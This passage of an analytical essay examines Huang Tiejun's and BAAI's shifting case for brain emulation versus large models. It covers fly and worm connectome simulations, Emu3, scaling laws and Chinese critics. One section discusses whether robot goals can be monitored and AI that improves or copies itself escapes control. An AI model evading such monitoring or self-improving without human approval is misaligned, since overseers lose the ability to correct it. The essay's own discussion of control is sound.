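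In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the images alone took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole human brain has more than a million times that volume, so images of it at the same resolution would take up about 1.7 zettabytes. That is nearly four million times the 460 terabytes needed for a bare list of its connections.

Mapping of smaller mammals' brains is also behind schedule. Huang and colleagues cite an international workshop in April 2016 whose participants hoped to map the brains of the fly, zebrafish, mouse and marmoset within ten years. That deadline has passed, and neither the mouse map nor the marmoset map is finished.

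### Running a connectome

The best evidence for Huang's case so far comes from the fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated over 125,000 neurons of its brain with the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses in the map. They determined whether a connection excites or inhibits from the neuron's chemical transmitter, which software can predict from the microscope pictures. The only value they could choose freely was the effect of a single synapse.

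When Shiu's team activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which other neurons would trigger feeding movements, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of those tested. The model did this without simulating dendrites, neuropeptides or learning. This supports Huang's premise that function comes from structure, at least for a short path from a taste to a movement.

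In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a version of this model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The connectome's role was mainly to select actions, since separately designed controllers moved the legs.

Larger simulations are less informative about function. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each simulated second took about 32 seconds. The team based the wiring on statistics for cell types and regions because no synapse-by-synapse map exists, and the cortex had no body to control. A Fudan University group has simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on more than 14,000 graphics processors. The group derived the connections from brain scans, which can't show individual synapses.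 The model imitates patterns of brain activity recorded in the scanner, but it has no human abilities.

BAAI has had more practical success with the heart. Huang says in 智东西 that BAAI's simulation reproduces the interactions between heart muscle cells, and that surgeons at Beijing's Anzhen Hospital use it during operations. The simulation shows that a faithful model of an organ's cells can be useful, but its builders knew what a heart does and could compare the model with a beating heart at every stage.

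The longest-running test of whether a map is enough involves the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986. Huang co-authored the December 2024 paper in *Nature Computational Science* that presented BAAIWorm, BAAI's model of the worm. The model includes 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement, each with its natural branching shape, which control a soft body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid.

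The team fitted the electrical properties of five representative neurons to recordings from real cells. The connectome gave the connections between neurons, but not the strength of the synapses or, reliably, which ones excite and which inhibit. The team adjusted these properties until the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in recordings from living worms. It also fitted the links between motor neurons and muscles. The simulated worm zigzagged towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do, and changing the network's structure altered both its neural activity and its movement.

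So the wiring matters, but getting this behaviour from it took 38 years and a good deal of other data. A later experiment suggests why the wiring wasn't enough by itself. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in living worms one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't wired to.

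Fostering, Huang's third step, is supposed to let a machine learn from the world, as a child does. BAAI instead adjusted its worm to match the activity of fully formed worm brains, so this fitting differs from fostering, though Huang could say it belongs to that step. To do the same for a person, BAAI would need recordings from individual neurons across a whole human brain, which nobody has. BAAI is collecting brain data on a large scale. 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026) reports that in June it released a neuroscience model, Brainμ 1.0, and a very large dataset for training AI. But human recordings usually come from scalp electrodes and scanners, which blur many thousands of neurons into one signal.

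## How large models changed Huang's position, and how others responded

In 2017 Huang thought artificial neural networks were too simple to produce AGI, which was one of his reasons for copying the brain. In early 2026 he told The Intellectual (知识分子), a Chinese science publication, that people had already found the path to AGI, which was next-token prediction with Transformers. Transformers are built from the kind of simplified unit he had earlier considered inadequate.

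### When he changed his mind

BAAI's spending changed before Huang's public statements did. Ren Xiaoning (2026) writes in *智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系* ("Humans and AI are parents and children") that BAAI under Huang put most of its effort and money into large models in 2020, when most people knew nothing about them. It released Wu Dao 1.0 and 2.0 in the first half of 2021. Wu Dao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3.

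Huang still described large models as one of three routes to general intelligence. In June 2023 he said they represent "static emergence based on big data", and contrasted this with the complex dynamics of brain-inspired intelligence. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), who quote the remark in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, another CSET study, take him to mean that general intelligence depends on combining all three routes. In July 2023, Cheng (2023), in *Large models to be key infrastructure in future*, reported Huang's forecast that large models would serve the whole of society like water, electricity and coal. That forecast is compatible with expecting them to fall short of AGI.

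In July 2024 Huang said that scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly as their size, data and computing power grow, would continue to hold. But he wanted machines to process information from several senses in real time as well as static data. His ranking therefore changed between then and early 2026, while BAAI was finishing its multimodal model Emu3 and releasing that model's successor.

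Huang still criticizes the reliance on static data. In the June 2026 interview with 智东西, he said that people learn from books but also have to act and get feedback, and that models need the same. He would collect the data from smart glasses and earphones that people wear while they work, and from brain-computer interfaces, because gathering it with remote-controlled robots costs too much.

### General intelligence "to a certain extent"

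Huang judges AGI by what a system can do. In the interview that Geopolitechs translated, he says that large models are more capable than many humans and have reached the level of the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Good evidence supports the second claim. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges picked GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, as the human 73% of the time. But the conversations lasted only five minutes, so they tested a model's ability to imitate a person more than the range of work it can do.

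Part of the change in Huang's position is a change of definition. His 2017 definition included self-awareness, as he says the 1990s definition of AGI did. Had he kept it, he could not say, as he did in 2026, that AGI exists.

He also says that any finite measurement shows only a small part of intelligence, which makes it harder for him to rely on tests. A model that passes many tests may still fail at things nobody thought to examine. "To a certain extent" describes that situation reasonably well, but it is too vague to check.

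Huang says prediction works because every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future. An animal, for example, decides from experience whether to flee a lion. But to make that decision, the animal has to want to stay alive as well as predict that the lion will catch it, and next-token prediction doesn't explain where such a preference would come from.

Huang says that he used to insist on understanding the principles of intelligence before building it, and that he eventually "liberated" himself from this view. He doesn't say when, but he was already arguing against it in 2017, so large models can't have changed his mind. They gave him a new example of building before understanding, and a reason to think that what is built doesn't have to resemble a brain.

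### Emu3 as evidence

Huang cites Emu3 as evidence from BAAI's own work, which the institute described in *Nature* in early 2026. Most systems that handle several kinds of data join specialised parts together. Image generators commonly use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Systems that answer questions about pictures often attach a separate image encoder to a language model. Emu3 uses next-token prediction both to generate images and to answer questions about them.

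*Emu3: Next-Token Prediction is All You Need* (2024), BAAI's first paper on the model, describes a tokeniser that turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 4,096 tokens, one for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. Each token is chosen from a list of 32,768. A Transformer with 8 billion parameters learns to predict these tokens in order, as it would predict words. To make a picture, it predicts all 4,096 tokens, and a decoder turns them into pixels.

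Emu3 did slightly better than the specialised models in BAAI's comparison. Human raters gave its pictures 70.0 points, against 66.9 for SDXL, a diffusion model from 2023. Across 12 tests of image understanding, it averaged 62.1, against 61.8 for LLaVA-1.6, which has a separate image encoder. On a video-generation benchmark, it scored 81.0, against 79.6 for OpenSora 1.2.

These results show that one training method works for text, pictures and video, which matters for Huang's argument because a method that had to be redesigned for each kind of data would be a poor candidate for general intelligence. But matching a picture generator at generating pictures falls far short of doing the range of tasks a human can. BAAI also fine-tuned one version of Emu3 to generate pictures and another to answer questions about them, so the two abilities came from the same initial training but ended up in separate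 models.

Compression is another limit. An uncompressed colour block of 8 by 8 pixels takes 1,536 bits. The tokeniser replaces it with one of 32,768 tokens, which takes 15 bits, or about a hundredth of the data. That is enough for a convincing picture, but a robot may need details that the tokeniser leaves out, such as a hairline crack in a cup.

Emu3 also doesn't show that next-token prediction is the only path. Huang argues that diffusion suits images but can't capture the relations between words. But in 2025 Shen Nie and colleagues presented LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter language model that uses a form of diffusion. It starts with a text whose words are all hidden and fills them in over several steps. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. BAAI itself used a related method to adapt Emu3.5, the 2025 successor to Emu3, to predict many image tokens in parallel, which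 made it generate images about 20 times faster.

Huang says Emu3.5 began to predict physical events and their causes as BAAI increased the model's size, data and computing power. BAAI's next project, Physis, is meant to predict the next physical state of a scene. In June 2026, 智东西 reported that Physis was still in training and that BAAI considered all four existing types of "world model" some distance from a real one.

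### What large models do for his argument

Huang sees a "bookish mindset" in people who say that a system nobody can explain isn't general intelligence. He makes the same objection to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model showed no new scientific advance. Huang says that if people wait for a full theory, they might not build AI even in 300 years.

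Large models support Huang's point here far better than glue or flutes do. Engineers built networks trained to predict words that could also write working programs, even though they had no theory that predicted this ability and still can't explain in detail how it works.

Engineers built large models without copying the brain. The Google researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 wanted a network that would translate well and train quickly on parallel processors, and they worked without a connectome or neuromorphic devices. Large models are therefore the best example of building intelligence before understanding it, but they are also the best evidence that engineers don't need the brain as a blueprint.

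Huang still says that structure determines function, but in 2026 he applies this principle to the Transformer, where he had earlier applied it to the brain's wiring. This is a considerable concession, because if a very different structure can produce general ability, the principle gives no special reason to copy the brain's structure.

The people who built large models also had a way to measure their progress. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that prediction error falls with size in a regular way:

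L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, N_c is a constant, and α is about 0.076. With enough data and training, a model ten times as large has an error about 16% lower, since 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. Builders could test small models cheaply to estimate how well a large one would perform before paying for it, much as the Wrights used their wind tunnel. However, prediction error is only a rough guide to intelligence.

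Someone copying a brain has no comparable way to check progress. They can't tell from a map with a tenth of the connections how intelligent the finished machine will be, and a machine with a tenth of the wiring may do nothing. I think large models therefore support a narrower rule than Huang's, which is that engineers can do without an explanation when they have an easy way to find out whether they are getting closer.

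### Robots, consciousness and control

The robots that companies sell mostly use vision-language-action models, which Huang describes as three models joined together. These are good enough for a particular job such as moving boxes. Huang says BAAI wants robots that use a world model, which would handle sight, hearing and decisions in one network and predict what happens next. He forecasts human-level robots in two to three years, by which he means robots with the common sense of a person who does ordinary physical work. He thinks a model of the world down to atoms and proteins will take much longer.

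He told reporters that BAAI would never let machines act as they pleased. He said people can monitor everything a robot perceives and intends, and can stop it before it acts, because it runs on chips and software. He also said that such machines won't develop deep ideas, like attacking someone, on their own. Yet at the same conference, Ren reports, he called AI a black box that humans can't control or guarantee to be purely beneficial.

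Both statements can be true if they refer to different things. Engineers can limit a robot's speed and force without understanding its model, because a circuit can cut the power when an arm pushes too hard, whatever the reason. But a robot can bring someone the wrong medicine without exceeding those limits. To prevent that, a monitor has to identify the robot's goal. A record of every number in the robot's network doesn't show that goal, just as a record of every transistor didn't explain the processor that Jonas and Kording studied.

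Huang's claim that a robot's intentions will be fully transparent is therefore much weaker than his claim that people can stop it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is less confident than Huang about monitoring. 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) summarises his September essay, in which he admits that no laboratory has solved the monitoring and alignment of advanced models. Monitoring is difficult partly because the models' reasoning is now mixed with calls to outside tools and exchanges with people and thousands of other AI agents. Huang also wants models to learn from live feedback, which would make monitoring harder because a robot that passed its safety tests in January could behave differently by June.

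Whitfield Diffie, the American cryptographer, proposed a stricter method in his opening speech at the same conference. Engineers would write an exact specification, then the program, then a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. This could work for the part of a robot that enforces speed limits. For the model itself, someone would have to specify good behaviour in advance, which takes a kind of theory that Huang's method deliberately starts without.

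Huang is pessimistic about controlling AI that improves itself, which in 2026 he called "feasible but not controllable" (可行但不可控). In March 2024 BAAI had hosted a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists whose joint statement said that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Huang's remark makes such a rule look more necessary, because people may have no further say once they have given approval. He still objects to dramatising the danger, and thinks AI and humans may be able to coexist rationally because AI needs electricity and humans need food. But people also need electricity, and data centres and farms can compete for the same land and water.

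Huang doesn't think AI is conscious in the narrow human sense, though he says it already behaves like something conscious. He also says nobody can credit AI with research entirely its own until it is self-aware, because a person still has to decide which problem needs solving.

Huang compares humans and AI to parents and children, who have conflicts but remain inseparable. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, was on stage with him and only partly agreed. Wang warned against human arrogance and said that people also feared fire when they first used it. He was replying directly to Huang, but he addressed the comparison and not Huang's method. The other responses below mostly concern routes to AGI in general.

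### CSET and the Chinese critics of large models

The 2025 CSET study places Huang among leading Chinese scientists who doubt that large models can reach general AI by themselves. It also says BAAI has a major stake in brain emulation. Its quotations from him date from 2023 and 2024, so readers who rely on it will miss the change in his position. It does not assess his argument for copying the brain. Hannas and colleagues were neutral about the choice of route in their 2022 study and said nobody knows for certain how advanced AI will arrive.

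The later study recommends that the United States fund alternatives to large models, because China's broader programme could give it an advantage. As evidence of that breadth, the study cites Beijing's May 2023 plan for general AI. In one section of the plan, four of the five items cover large models and the last covers new paths, including embodied and brain-inspired AI. The researchers also reviewed 63 papers and picked out 24 that deal with weaknesses of large models. These papers show that such research exists in China, but they can't show how common the doubts are, because they were chosen for discussing those weaknesses.

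Hannas and colleagues write that there is "no theoretical basis" for expecting reasoning to emerge from next-word prediction. Huang would answer that no such basis was needed, and results have supported him. They report that the best AI systems solved around 30% of the puzzles in the ARC reasoning test, while humans averaged 80%. But OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% in December 2024, a month before the study appeared. By September 2026, 观察者网 was describing systems that write difficult programs and disprove mathematical conjectures.

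Among the scientists quoted in the study, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences comes closest to Huang's old position. He says that truly meaningful AI must mirror the brain's structure, but also its mechanisms and the laws of evolution, which would take considerable understanding. Xu Bo and Poo Mu-ming would keep large models and improve them. For example, they suggest replacing backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, which requires a lot of computation, with learning rules closer to the brain's.

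Zhu Songchun rejects the large-model route altogether. He once compared China's large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. In a long speech published in July 2026, *朱松纯两万字演讲*, he describes the claim that "large models are AGI" and the scaling law as technical misjudgements that companies use to attract investment. He argues that a language model matches statistical patterns in sequences of words and has no real understanding, reasoning or grasp of causes. His own programme has five levels, starting with philosophy and mathematics and ending with execution, which is the reverse of Huang's order.

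Zhu also complains that some important Chinese AI conferences invite American experts to repeat an American story about scaling. He doesn't name the conferences. BAAI's conference invites American experts, but that isn't enough evidence that he was attacking Huang.

His claim that large models do not reason is hard to defend when they settle open mathematical questions. According to the same speech, in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend foreign access to its most advanced models on grounds of national security. Governments can be mistaken about a technology, but this order is some evidence against the view that the importance of large models is mostly marketing.

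Zhu has a better point when he says a general agent must set its own goals, since a model that works on whatever people give it doesn't set its own. Huang concedes much the same when he says that a person still has to choose the problem. But they disagree about whether a machine without its own goals should be called general.

### The remaining case for brain-inspired systems

Because of large models, supporters of imitating the brain now talk less about how to reach general intelligence at all and more about how to reach it cheaply. In the interview that Ji published, Zhang Xu says that mainstream AI has hit a bottleneck because it depends on huge amounts of data and on graphics processors. He expects brain-inspired personal computers in ordinary homes within five years. Families, hospitals and companies could then train models on their own machines without sending private data elsewhere.

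Zhang also says that brain-inspired systems are transparent and avoid the false statements that large models produce. He gives no test results for this, and he helps set up companies in the field. A network doesn't become easy to explain because its units send spikes. Neurons in the brain also send spikes, and Huang wanted to postpone explaining the brain because it is so difficult.

Li Guoqi's team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has gone further than most in building such a system. Zhao Guangli (2026), in *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索* ("A young team's 'non-mainstream' exploration"), describes the team's two spiking language models, 瞬悉 1.0 and 2.0. Li noticed in 2023 that a large model trains on whole texts in parallel but answers one word at a time, while a brain keeps updating what it remembers and lets the rest fade. He wanted units with richer internal behaviour than the simple point-like units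 of ordinary networks. The team trained versions with 7 and 76 billion parameters on a cluster of 512 Chinese accelerator chips.

The gains are largest on very long texts. A standard Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons, or 8 trillion for 4 million tokens. Li's models instead keep much of the earlier text in a compact memory, which they update as they process it. With 4 million tokens, version 1.0 produced its first word over 100 times faster than mainstream models. Version 2.0 cut training costs to a tenth and still produced its first word more than ten times faster, while losing less than 0.7% in accuracy.

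This is a practical success for ideas taken from the brain, but not for Huang's 2017 plan. Li's team didn't reproduce any brain's wiring. It made the smaller version of 1.0 by converting Qwen2.5, an ordinary large model from Alibaba, and training it further on next-token prediction. Li says the direction is valuable but "still far" from really working.
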